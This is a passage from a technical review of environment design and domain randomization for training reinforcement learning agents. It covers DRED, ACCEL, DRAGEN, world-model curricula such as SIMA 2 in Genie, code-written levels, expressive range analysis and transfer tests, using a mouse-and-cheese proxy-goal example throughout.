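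DRED (data-regularised environment design) fits a generative model to the samples. The tested version uses a neural network that compresses each level into a list of numbers and reconstructs the level from that list. To create a new level, the program takes a list partway between those of two samples and decodes it. More than 70% of these levels are solvable, and the solvable ones tend to keep the pattern of moss and lava. The program stores a new level only if the agent has solved it at least once. Training begins on the samples alone and gradually draws more from the whole store.

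The table shows the percentage of levels solved after training, averaged over five runs. The edge cases have 2 to 5 times less moss than the samples, and half of them also have 2 to 5 times more lava. The large mazes have nine times the area.

| Training levels | 512 samples | 2,048 new in-context levels | 448 edge cases | 216 large mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRED with the generative model | 100 | 95 | 87 | 46 |
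| DRED with random edits instead | 98 | 89 | 80 | 34 |
| Samples only, chosen by PLR | 100 | 79 | 45 | 10 |
| Samples only, chosen uniformly | 99 | 77 | 40 | 13 |
| ACCEL, starting from the samples | 66 | 57 | 41 | 13 |
| Domain randomization | 48 | 49 | 46 | 16 |
| ACCEL | 34 | 36 | 31 | 6 |
| Robust PLR | 28 | 29 | 19 | 2 |

DRED with the generative model achieved about 1.2 times the return of the best existing method on new in-context levels, twice the return on the edge cases and three times the return on the large mazes.

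ACCEL's agent solved only about a third of the sample levels, but it had become good at a different task. Its average return was 0.66 higher on the levels it trained on than on the samples, which implies a return of about 0.93 on its training levels. The usual measure of overfitting, the difference between returns on the samples and on new in-context levels, was close to zero because the agent did equally badly on both.

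### Why the right starting levels did not prevent drift

One version of ACCEL began with all 512 samples in its store but still solved only 66% of them after training. ACCEL's edit rule helps explain this. Each edit changes up to three tiles at random, regardless of their distance from the goal, so repeated edits weaken the link between moss and goal. If an edit overwrites the goal, the program puts the goal somewhere else and leaves the moss where it was. Three random changes among 225 tiles hit the goal about once in 75 edits. After 50 rounds of editing, about half the levels would have had their goal moved at least once, ignoring selection.

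Selection can make the drift worse. A level where moss leads away from the goal is difficult for an agent that has learned to follow moss, so the level's estimated regret may be high enough for ACCEL to keep it and edit it again. The score does not measure whether a level still resembles the samples.

The version of DRED with random edits used the same edit rule as this version of ACCEL, but it solved 98% of the samples. According to Garcin and colleagues, the two differed only in their training schedule. DRED trained on the samples first and gradually added edited levels, while ACCEL drew from the whole store from the beginning. They found that out-of-context levels did the most harm early in training. Much of DRED's advantage over ACCEL therefore came from continued practice on the samples, and the generative model improved the results further.

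Garcin and colleagues designed the maze to expose this kind of drift, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks. The results for ACCEL with the right starting levels also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points on the new in-context levels.

### The price of caution

A single policy may also have to give up performance in one level to avoid disaster in another. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a policy trained on widely different dynamics may choose actions that are safe across the whole range, and so behave conservatively even on the robot it was designed for.

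An example adapted from Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, makes it possible to calculate this price. A system's state $x$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=a x_t+u_t+w_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is the control and $w_t$ is random noise with a variance of 1. The true value of $a$ is 1.05, so without control the state grows by 5% per step. Each step costs $x_t^2+1000u_t^2$, which makes strong control expensive. The controller is $u_t=-g x_t$ with a fixed gain $g$. It keeps the state bounded only if $a-g$ is between −1 and 1, and its long-run cost per step is then

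$$\frac{1+1000g^2}{1-(1.05-g)^2}.$$

| What the designer assumes about $a$ | Gain | Cost in the real system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 1.01 (a slightly wrong estimate) | 0.042 | Unlimited, because the state keeps growing |
| Exactly 1.05 (correct) | 0.106 | 112 |
| Anywhere from 0.95 to 1.15 | More than 0.15 | More than 123 |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8 | More than 0.8 | More than 683 |

A small margin for error prevents a disaster and raises the cost to about 10% above the best controller's. With the widest range, the cost is at least six times the best controller's, because a gain strong enough for $a=1.8$ is excessive for $a=1.05$. No training method can avoid this if the gain is fixed. A controller with memory could estimate $a$ from the first few steps and then reduce its gain.

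Fujinami and colleagues analyse the general problem, with several state variables and unknown parameters that the designer estimates from $N$ experiments on the real system. They compare three ways to choose a controller:

- *Certainty equivalence* treats the estimate as exact.
- *Domain randomization* minimizes the average cost over a distribution around the estimate.
- *Robust control* minimizes the worst regret over a region that very probably contains the true parameters.

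With enough data, the cost above the optimum is at most proportional to these quantities:

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}\ \text{ for the first two methods,}\qquad \frac{d\,\lVert HF^{-1}\rVert}{N}\ \text{ for robust control.}$$

$H$ measures how sensitive the control cost is to errors in each parameter, $F$ measures how much one experiment reveals about the parameters, and $d$ is the number of parameters. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the parameters' contributions, while the expression for robust control counts each one as if it were the worst. If three parameters contribute 10, 1 and 1, the first expression is $12/N$ and the second is $30/N$. No method can improve on the first rate by more than a constant factor. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is slower, but they have not proved it.

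Domain randomization achieves the best rate only if its distribution narrows as data accumulate. The bound includes a penalty proportional to the variance of the distribution, so doubling every range quadruples the penalty. If the designer keeps the ranges fixed, more data do not reduce it.

They could not prove that a wide distribution helps when data are scarce, because they could not rule out that a controller with a low average cost does very badly near the true parameters. They did prove that, in many systems, their guarantee for robust control requires fewer experiments than their guarantees for the other two methods. In simulations of a system with three state variables, robust control and domain randomization both stabilized the system with less data than certainty equivalence needed. Domain randomization then improved faster than robust control. All of these results assume that the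 true system has the linear form given to the designer, so they don't cover unmodelled effects.

More varied training does not always make a policy worse under ordinary conditions. Cha and colleagues trained policies for the TOCABI humanoid with either random-network torques or parameter randomization. In a simulator with the robot's standard settings, both kinds of policy followed commands about as accurately. When they drew the simulator's parameters from the usual training ranges, the policies trained with random-network torques succeeded in 99.7% of trials, and those trained with parameter randomization succeeded in 94.1%.

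### Choosing which error to risk

Researchers who favour UED can reply that nobody knows the deployment distribution in advance. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) starts from the need for agents in high-risk settings to cope with unfamiliar scenarios. A generator fitted to samples protects mainly against variations on those samples. DRED's edge cases changed the amount of moss and lava, but moss still pointed towards the goal. None of the test sets reversed this cue, and an agent that relies on moss would probably do badly if the cue were reversed.

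This objection is sound, but widening the level space can still reduce performance. In the cave example, following the moss succeeds in 90% of ordinary caves and 10% of reversed ones, while choosing at random succeeds in 50% of both. If $q$ is the probability that deployment is in reversed caves, following the moss has the higher success rate whenever $q$ is below 50%. If a failure in a reversed cave is 19 times as harmful as one in an ordinary cave, following the moss is better only when $q$ is below 5%. He and Xu make the same point about robots, saying that conservatism helps when the target is unknown and failure is very harmful, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly.

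The developer therefore has to choose between two kinds of error. If training leaves out levels that occur in deployment, the agent can fail in a way that did not show up in training, as the dish-seeking mouse did. Including levels that never occur in deployment can reduce performance on the levels that do.

Training on too few levels also makes them easier for the agent to memorize. In the DRED experiments, agents trained uniformly on the 512 samples solved 99% of those but only 77% of new in-context levels. Garcin and colleagues also trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. A simple classifier could identify the current level from the network's internal activity 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* points out that minimax regret over a small training set does not discourage memorization.

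Extra variety can help even when it doesn't match the target. Costales and Nikolaidis tested their racing agents on 20 Formula 1 tracks, and the agent trained on DIVA's tracks outperformed one trained directly on the target distribution that DIVA sampled from. They suggest that DIVA's tracks had fewer but sharper bends, which happened to prepare the agent well, but they did not test this explanation.

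Adding levels hurts performance on the original ones least when the agent can observe how they differ. The mouse sees both the cheese and the dish, so training with the two apart need not make it perform worse when they are together. Hidden differences, such as an unknown friction or a reversed cue, can force a compromise unless the agent has time to identify them. For these, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomizing around the remaining uncertainty while preserving plausible dependencies between parameters.

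Even with better optimization, the developer still has to choose the level space. Monette and colleagues provide a UED algorithm that provably converges in the zero-sum setting, but it takes the level space as given. If none of the 512 samples contains a reversed cave, the developer has to use other knowledge to decide whether to include one.

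## Generators that are learned or that write programs

Learned generators, and generators that write code, can produce kinds of level that no programmer listed. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, explain why a developer might want one. A teacher that picks levels within a fixed simulator changes only how often, and in what order, the agent gets experiences that the simulator already offers. Suppose the simulator draws level $\theta$ with probability $p(\theta)$, and the teacher reweights the levels by a score $w(\theta)$:

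$$q(\theta)=\frac{w(\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}w(\theta')\,p(\theta')} .$$

If $p(\theta)=0$, then $q(\theta)=0$, whatever the score. Edits like ACCEL's can reach levels that the random generator never draws, but only if the encoding can express them.

Jiang and colleagues use the example of a virtual assistant that handles websites for its user. If it trains in a fixed simulation of the web, it never practises on page designs that the simulation lacks. They want developers to keep extending the simulation by looking for where the assistant does badly, collecting data there and adding it to the simulation.

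Data that the assistant collects during use are a poor substitute. An assistant that finds good deals on Amazon visits Amazon more often, so most of the new data come from Amazon. The simulation then improves mainly there, and the assistant may never discover that another shop is cheaper.

### Searching over programs

Jiang and colleagues also describe a more ambitious scheme, in which a large generative model writes each environment as a program. They expect most of its programs to be malformed, and many of the rest to describe tasks that nobody cares about. Once the search finds programs that work, it may also get stuck on minor variations of them. Their proposed search therefore picks the program $m$ that maximizes

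$$C(m,\pi)+\alpha_D\sum_{m_i\in\hat{\mathcal M}}\Delta_D(m,m_i)-\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\Delta_G(m,m_k).$$

$C(m,\pi)$ is how much the current policy $\pi$ could learn from the program, which a developer might measure by regret. The second term rewards distance from the best programs found so far, $\hat{\mathcal M}$. The third penalizes distance from seed programs $m_k$ that a person supplies. Jiang and colleagues call this *grounding*.

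Grounding keeps the search relevant, but it can also restore the original limit. Suppose the only seed program is the mouse's maze with the dish always on the cheese, and distance is the number of changed lines. Placing the dish separately takes one changed line. If the grounding weight is 2, the penalty for that change is 2, while the regret it exposes is at most 1, so the seed scores higher unless the diversity bonus makes up the difference. A smaller weight allows the separate dish, along with programs in which the cheese is poisonous or the walls move. The developer sets these weights instead of parameter ranges, and Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer a specific method for carrying out the search.

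### A level space that contains every environment

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes Jeff Clune's 2019 proposal to train agents in a *Darwin-complete* search space, one that includes any type of environment. Clune suggested that a neural network could provide such a space by predicting the next state of any world after any action.

Completeness is easy to get in principle, because any general-purpose programming language can express every environment that a computer can simulate. Producing useful environments is difficult. A program that types 500 characters at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard has about a $10^{-989}$ chance of typing one particular 500-character program.

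A complete level space would also make the minimax regret guarantee worthless. For any number $n$, such a space contains $n$ levels that look identical and have $n$ buttons. In each level, a different button gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and the first press ends the episode. Every policy presses some button with probability at most $1/n$, so its regret is at least $1-1/n$ in the level where that button gives the reward. This bound approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so if returns lie between 0 and 1, every policy has a worst-case regret of 1. Even a policy that never moves is therefore optimal under minimax regret.

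If $\Theta$ includes every possible level just to ensure that it contains the deployment level, the resulting bound is uninformative about that level. The stricter objective of Beukman and colleagues offers no guarantee in this case, because its theory requires a finite level space.

In practice, a generator's usefulness depends on how likely it is to produce relevant levels and how many levels the developer can generate. The maze runs of Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew about 1.6 million levels. For a 95% chance of at least one revealing level in such a run, the generator has to produce one about every 530,000 draws. If a language model writes each level as a program and the developer can generate only 1,000, the required rate is about one in 330. One revealing level may not be enough, since domain randomization failed when the share of such levels was 0.1%. A slow generator with an unlimited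 format can therefore be less useful than a fast one with a narrow format that includes the right variation.

### Searching a learned space of objects

DRED's generative model mixes existing levels by way of their compressed lists of numbers. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, use a similar model, an *autoencoder*, to search among such lists, called *latent* representations, for harder levels, which a *decoder* network then rebuilds. Their method, DRAGEN, works on things that are awkward to describe with a few parameters, such as the shape of a mug:

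1. Run the current policy on every training object and record its cost, which is high when the policy does badly.
2. Train the autoencoder, together with a *cost predictor* that estimates an object's cost from its latent numbers. Limit the predictor's Lipschitz constant, so that nearby points have similar predicted costs.
3. Start from the latent point $z_0$ of an existing object and move it in small steps to increase $\tilde C(z)-\lambda d(z,z_0)$. Here $\tilde C$ is the predicted cost, $d$ is distance in the latent space, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away.
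4. Decode the new points into objects, add them to the training set and train the policy again.

The search approximates the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of distributions over whole levels, whereas the balls around a nominal model contained distributions over the next state. This ball is centred on the latent points of the training objects, and its radius $\rho$ limits how far those points can move on average.

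In the main experiment, a robot arm had to grasp household-like objects. Ren and Majumdar trained it on 255 synthetic objects and tested it on 205 others from different categories. They then ran three policies per method on a real arm with 40 common objects, for 120 grasps per method.

| Training objects | Simulated test, friction 0.4 | Successful real grasps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals plus DRAGEN's | 88% | 116 of 120 |
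| Originals plus an existing set of adversarial shapes | 83% | 109 of 120 |
| Originals plus randomly assembled shapes | 81% | 108 of 120 |
| Originals only | 75% | 101 of 120 |

DRAGEN's objects looked like distorted versions of real ones, whereas the randomly assembled shapes were mostly unrealistic. Every policy failed on one wooden cube that was nearly as wide as the open gripper.

In a second task, a pendulum with a camera on it had to swing up by watching a picture of a handwritten digit. With the digit 6, the policy scored 0.84 on new handwriting when each search step aimed to raise the predicted cost by 20% of its observed range. It scored 0.79 with a target of 5%. With a target of 50%, it scored only 0.51 because the generated pictures became too difficult.

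### What DRAGEN's guarantee covers

The bound behind the method takes two lines. Let $\phi(z_0)$ be the largest value of $\tilde C(z)-\lambda d(z,z_0)$ over all $z$. Then for every $z$ and $z_0$,

$$\tilde C(z)\le \phi(z_0)+\lambda d(z,z_0).$$

Any distribution $P$ in the ball comes from moving the training points by $\rho$ or less on average. Averaging both sides gives

$$\mathbb E_{P}\big[\tilde C(z)\big]\le \mathbb E\big[\phi(z_0)\big]+\lambda\rho .$$

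This bounds only the predicted cost. The true cost comes from a physics simulator that the method can't differentiate, so Ren and Majumdar use the predictor instead. If the predictor is off by at most $e$ everywhere in the ball, the bound on true cost is higher by $e$. The predictor learns from objects the policy has already tried, but the search moves away from those objects, so a small training error doesn't guarantee a small $e$. Gradient steps may also miss the largest value, which would make the measured $\phi$ too low.

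The decoder is another limit because the ball covers only objects the decoder can produce. In the grasping task, every object is rigid, so no point in the latent space represents a wet sponge or a half-full bottle. Friction also stayed at 0.3 throughout training. Ren and Majumdar list the autoencoder's trouble with fine detail and its dependence on the training set as limitations.

Learning an encoding can remove variation that the original format allowed. Suppose an autoencoder trains on generator A's mazes, written in the three-position encoding. The cheese and the dish always have the same coordinates in these mazes, so the autoencoder can rebuild every maze perfectly while storing only one of the two positions. If it does, any change in the latent space that moves the cheese also moves the dish, as in the two-position encoding, even though the original format can separate them.

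### Environment design inside a world model

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. An agent can train inside it without access to the original simulator. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) combined a world model with environment design in seven Procgen games.

The data for each game consisted of a million recorded steps of play on 200 levels by expert, half-trained and random agents. One network learned to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions, and another learned to predict rewards and the end of an episode. Both networks then stayed fixed while a new agent trained on their predictions.

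In this set-up, a level is a recorded starting frame plus a number of steps to imagine, between 5 and 22. The teacher is a version of prioritized level replay that gives high scores to levels where the agent did better than its value network had predicted.

The table gives the average return over three runs on Procgen levels outside the 200. The middle column shows results for the same world model with random starts and lengths.

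| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random levels | World model, selected levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

With random levels, the world model did about as well as the best method that learned directly from the recordings. Selecting levels raised the return by a further 16% to 41%, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the imagined levels.

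The test levels come from the same Procgen programs as the recordings, so the shift is within Procgen's level space. The teacher's level space is smaller, because a million starting frames and 18 possible lengths give at most 18 million pairs of frame and length, all beginning in the 200 recorded levels. The world model is partly random, so it can continue the same start in different ways, but Güzel and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of its scenarios depends on how diverse the recordings are.

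The score has a weakness here that it would not have with a hand-written simulator. If the network wrongly predicts a reward, the agent receives more than it expected, which raises the score just as a real discovery would. The teacher may then replay the starting frames where the network is wrong. The selected levels clearly helped on the real games in these experiments, so such errors can't have dominated, but the risk grows as the agent moves further from the recorded play.

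### SIMA 2 in Genie 3

Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, is a world model of much wider scope. It turns a text description or an image into a scene that a user can walk through with a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, plays three-dimensional games from the picture on the screen. The SIMA Team describes SIMA 2's training in Genie 3 as the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside a universal world model of the kind Clune proposed.

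A Gemini model uses the scene to set a task that the agent, SIMA 2, can probably achieve, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. SIMA 2 tries the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The team trained it in urban scenes and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved finding the way to something.

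Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. In the natural scenes, the trained agent beat the original on most tasks. The agent therefore learned something that carries over from streets to forests, but Genie 3 generated both kinds of scene and Gemini did all the scoring. If Genie 3 simulates slippery ground incorrectly in cities, it probably does so in forests too, and this test wouldn't reveal the error.

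The same training procedure had a more independent test in ASKA, a commercial Viking game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. The original agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, while the new one passed the threshold on all of them after several rounds of practice. Gemini again scored these attempts. In a separate run, people directed the trained agent through the game's sequence of technologies, and it got much further than before, building a shelter within an hour. The game's code determines whether a shelter exists, so lenient scoring can't explain that result.

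### Errors in generated worlds

When Google DeepMind presented Genie 3 in 2025, it acknowledged that the model couldn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy and had trouble with written text, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated*. In one demonstration, deer that the presenters added to a scene moved unrealistically. Google has since announced an extension that uses real locations from Street View, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*.

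On October 27, 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Scenes stay coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the trial version of Genie 3, according to a report by The Verge cited in 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges objects and visual details can still drift.

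Drift matters more for training than for entertainment. If a door disappears while the agent is looking elsewhere, remembering where it was has no value, and the agent may learn not to remember such things. Small errors also add up. The bound from Fickinger and colleagues' proof for an imperfect simulator also applies to a learned one, and it includes a penalty of $2H^2\Delta$ for $H$ steps with an error of $\Delta$ per step. At ten decisions a second, two minutes is 1,200 steps. To keep the penalty below a tenth of the largest possible return, $\Delta$ must be below about 0.00004. No published measurement suggests that a video model predicts the next state of the physical world that accurately. The bound is a worst case, so a policy may transfer anyway, but showing that it does requires evidence from the real system.

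Genie 4 uses Gemini models to keep a scene consistent. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page, one model anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, while others reason about what should happen next. In an example from 虎嗅网, a stove catches fire, so there should be smoke, the sprinklers should come on and people should react. Such reasoning makes generated events more plausible, but plausible events are a biased sample of what can happen. If the sprinklers nearly always work in generated kitchens, an agent could learn to wait for them. A developer can ask for a kitchen with broken sprinklers, but only if they think of that possibility.

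### Levels written as code

Writing levels as programs, as in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, can address the hardest kind of omission, a missing rule or object that no change to a parameter list can add. In the mouse's maze, a few new lines of code could add a patrolling guard, a locked door or a second dish.

How much a program can change depends on the code it calls. A level that only places shapes in the Kinetix physics engine uses the engine's formula for friction, so it can't break the equation linking the friction of four shapes. To do that, the program would have to replace the formula. Software that controls a robot simulator is similarly limited, because it is easy to write a new arrangement of stairs but hard to write a correct model of gear play.

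Code is easier to inspect than a video model. The rules and the position of the door stay the same throughout an episode, and a person can read how the program calculates the reward. Running the code immediately exposes many malformed programs. Checking whether the task can be solved is much harder. No algorithm can do this for every program, since a program could open the exit only when some other computation finishes, and deciding whether a computation ever finishes is the halting problem. A limit on the number of steps makes the question answerable in principle, but an agent with four moves and 128 steps has about $10^{77}$ possible action sequences, which is too many to try them all.

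Regret has the same difficulty, because a newly invented game has no oracle like the one in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. A generator can write a solution along with each level, and running that solution proves that the level is solvable. If the solution earns $r$, then

$$G(\pi;\theta)\ge r-V(\pi;\theta).$$

This gives a lower bound on regret, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. It can also miss the levels that matter most. If the generator's solution for a maze sends the mouse to the dish, that solution earns 0 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the estimated regret is 0, as it is when PAIRED's student and antagonist both seek the dish.

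### Rewards in unfamiliar levels

A new level needs a reward as well as rules, and mistakes in the reward can reverse what the agent learns. Jiang and colleagues require that the right behaviour in one level not conflict with the right behaviour in another. A generator that writes hundreds of reward functions can easily break this requirement, for example by rewarding "the item on the plate" in some mazes and "the cheese" in others.

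The SIMA Team have Gemini judge the videos instead of writing reward functions. They adjusted its scoring instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. Agreement on ordinary recordings is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of ordinary videos, but in levels where the cheese and the dish are apart, it approves of a mouse at the dish 60% of the time and a mouse at the cheese only 40%. If such levels make up 1% of the test set, the judge's overall accuracy is still about 94%. But an agent trained on its judgments will learn to prefer the dish in the very levels meant to correct it.

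A score out of 100 does not measure regret either, because the highest achievable score may be below 100. An agent that scores 20 might be 80 points short of what is possible, or the task might be impossible to complete because the task setter asked for a mushroom that the scene does not contain.

Using one family of models for several jobs adds to the problem because the models may miss the same dangers. In SIMA 2's training, Gemini models set the tasks and judge the results, and the agent is also a Gemini model. Suppose the task setter and the judge each miss 10% of the relevant dangers. If they miss dangers independently, 1% would get past both. If they miss the same dangers, 10% would get past both, and the second model would add nothing as a check.

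### Where new information comes from

A world model doesn't help the two developers who trained on generator A, one rewarding the cheese and the other the dish. If each fits a world model to recordings of the mouse's play, their recordings are identical, including the rewards, so their world models and the agents trained inside them are alike too. One developer's agent therefore still has high regret in some levels where the cheese and the dish are apart. A generator fitted only to data from $\Theta$ can produce levels outside $\Theta$, but the data contain no information about which reward is right there.

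A model trained on text and video from elsewhere brings information that generator A lacks, and so does a written instruction. If one developer writes "the mouse should reach the cheese" and the other writes "the mouse should reach the dish", their systems receive different inputs. A language model could then write a maze in which the two objects are apart and reward the mouse for reaching the one the developer named. This is an advantage over a learned simulator without such knowledge, and the developer need not have suspected the proxy goal. However, the generator must separate the objects often enough and apply the instruction correctly when it does.

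Generated code has another advantage for software agents, such as the virtual assistant of Jiang and colleagues. The deployment environment is itself a program, so a simulation can in principle match it exactly, and a developer who has the source code can train the agent on the actual software. Part of the gap between simulation and deployment remains, because other companies' websites change without notice and the people who use them do not follow a program.

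A language model trained on engineering textbooks can include play in a robot's gears and write the equations for it, which would have prevented some failed transfers from simulation to real robots. But the amount of play in a particular robot's gears, which might be half a degree or two degrees, can't be found in textbooks. Developers have to measure it on the robot or choose a range wide enough to include it.

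## How to measure coverage and test beyond it

After choosing a hand-written or learned generator, a developer still has to find out which levels it produces and how the agent performs in levels it doesn't produce. Researchers who study generated games have worked on the first problem since at least 2010, when Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead introduced *expressive range analysis*. *The Right Variety* (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023) describes it as a common way to compare generators.

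### Plotting what a generator produces

The analysis takes four steps:

1. Choose two metrics, which are numbers that a program can calculate for any level. Smith and Whitehead used *linearity*, a measure of how flat a platform-game level is, and *leniency*, a measure of how easy it is.
2. Generate a large sample of levels and calculate both metrics for each one.
3. Divide the plane into cells and count the levels in each cell, which gives a heatmap.
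4. Look for crowded and empty regions.

Generator B in the mouse's maze example places the cheese and the dish independently. One way to measure its coverage is to plot the number of walls in each maze against the length of the shortest route from the mouse to the cheese. Each of the 169 squares has a 25% chance of being a wall, so the average maze has about 42 walls, and nearly all mazes in a sample of 10,000 have between 25 and 60.

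A region of the heatmap can be empty for three reasons, and it looks the same in each case. The levels may be impossible. For example, a maze without walls can't have a shortest route of 30 steps, because opposite corners are only 24 steps apart. The levels may also be in $\Theta$ but rare, like mazes with 72 or more walls, which the generator produces about once in two million draws. Or the encoding may be unable to express the levels that belong there.

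Generator A, which always puts the cheese on the dish, gives the same plot as generator B apart from sampling noise, because neither metric involves the dish. The plot therefore doesn't show the one difference that matters for the wrong goal. Adding the distance between the cheese and the dish as a metric would reveal it, since that distance is zero in all of A's levels. Withington and Tokarchuk describe this weakness in general terms, noting that a plot can show plenty of variety in two metrics while every level has nearly the same value of a third.

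### Choosing metrics

Withington and Tokarchuk looked for a systematic way to pick the two metrics. They calculated 18 metrics for 9,015 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, nearly all from nine generators, and scored each of the 153 possible pairs on three criteria:

- Playable levels should be spread across the plot. They divided it into 20 by 20 cells and averaged how far a game-playing program got in the levels of each cell.
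- The two metrics should not predict each other. The score is $1-|\rho|$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between them.
- Together, the two should predict the metrics left out of the plot. For each omitted metric, they took the stronger of its correlations with the plotted ones, then averaged the results.

The best pair overall was the density of places where Mario can stand and Mario's average height during play. These two are almost uncorrelated with each other, but their average correlation with the other 16 metrics is only 0.55. The highest average for any pair was 0.61. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in ranks, so even the recommended plot leaves out most of what the omitted metrics measure.

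The method would not have helped with generator A, because the distance between the cheese and the dish never varies in A's levels, and a procedure based on correlations would not select a quantity that never varies. A developer should therefore also list every quantity that stays constant across the sample, though the list will include only quantities that someone thought to calculate.

Withington and Tokarchuk also found that some later researchers calculated leniency as average difficulty and others as the number of rewards minus the number of enemies, so two plots with the same labels may not be comparable. For robustness, a useful metric tracks whether a level requires different behaviour. PATA-EC, the measure from Enhanced POET, approximates this by comparing how existing agents rank, but it misses differences that affect all of them equally.

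### Measuring one step and filling the gaps

Many generators work in stages, such as drawing a landscape and then adding a village. In *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis*, Hervé, Withington and colleagues (2023) measure what a single stage changes. They calculated 13 metrics of what a player can see and reach from a given spot, such as the visible area and the longest line of sight. They then compressed these into two numbers by *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sums that preserve the most variation. The *generative shift* of a spot is the distance between its pair of numbers before the stage and its pair after. A developer can rank spots by this distance to choose which ones to inspect.

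Compressing the 13 metrics into two numbers retained about 65% of their variation. Hervé and colleagues note that quite different changes can produce the same shift, so the plots are harder to interpret than plots of ordinary metrics. They examined two of 20 settlement generators, on one map.

The same comparison would work for ACCEL's edits to stored levels. The preserving edit rule changes only walls and the mouse's start, so the number of walls would shift but the distance between cheese and dish would not. A developer who saw that distance shift by exactly zero over thousands of edits would know that the search could never separate the two objects.

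Bazzaz and Cooper (2025), in *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, target the empty regions directly. They plotted segments of Mario levels by density (the number of tiles that are not background) and difficulty (the number of enemy and hazard tiles). Their program picks a cell of this plot with few levels and uses a constraint solver to search for a level with exactly those two counts. The level must also follow local tile patterns learned from the original game. The solver finds a level, establishes that none exists, or runs out of time after 15 minutes.

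They gave each of three sets of pattern rules 12 hours:

| Pattern rules | Attempts | Level found | No level exists | Out of time | Average time to find a level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 200 | 177 | 2 | 21 | 150 seconds |
| Medium | 294 | 282 | 2 | 10 | 8 seconds |
| Loose | 315 | 313 | 2 | 0 | 1 second |

The encoding and pattern rules could therefore fill most of the sparse cells, and only a handful were impossible to fill. Random generation from the same rules covered a much smaller and different part of the plot. Looser rules filled more cells but also produced odder levels, with pipes at unusual heights.

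In the maze, a developer could ask such a solver for a level with the cheese and the dish five squares apart. The solver would return one under the three-position encoding, but would report that none exists under the two-position encoding, which stores one shared square for both objects. This would tell the developer whether such levels are missing because of the encoding or because of the sampling, which a heatmap cannot show. Bazzaz and Cooper's version handles only metrics that count tiles, and they leave more complex ones such as linearity to future work.

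### Three grades of transfer test

Coverage plots describe levels but don't show how well an agent performs on levels it did not train on. Researchers measure this by testing the agent on such levels without further training, but these tests differ greatly in how far they go beyond the training levels.

| Grade | Test levels | Example in the mouse's maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | Inside $\Theta$, but training almost never produces them | Two long walls with one gap each |
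| Larger | The same format with a higher limit on size or number | A maze 25 squares wide |
| Inexpressible | Impossible without a new parameter or rule | A patrolling guard |

Larger and inexpressible levels are both outside $\Theta$. The minimax regret theorem covers only rare levels, and then only if training reached an equilibrium.

*Four Rooms*, one of the tests that Dennis and colleagues used for PAIRED in 2020, is an example of a rare level. Their teacher could place up to 50 walls on a 13-by-13 grid. A cross-shaped wall with a doorway in each arm needs only 21, well within that limit, but scattering 21 walls at random would produce such a cross about once in $2.5\times10^{23}$ draws. The level is also easy, because the route to the goal is nearly straight. Kinetix's handmade levels and the revealing levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are also rare, but they are much harder for an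 agent trained on random levels.

Two harder tests were *Labyrinth*, a spiral, and *Maze*, which has many dead ends. PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts at Labyrinth and 18% at Maze, while agents trained on random levels never reached it in either. These results became the standard evidence that a regret-maximizing teacher prepares agents for unfamiliar mazes.

The comparison did not isolate the teacher's effect because, according to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, the random levels had a budget of 25 walls, half of what PAIRED's teacher could use. In the 2021 paper's own experiments, every method could use 50 walls, and random sampling did better than PAIRED. After about 500 million training steps, random sampling and all the replay methods solved almost every test maze, apart from Maze and *PerfectMaze*. Raising the wall limit had made up for much of what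 the teacher provided.

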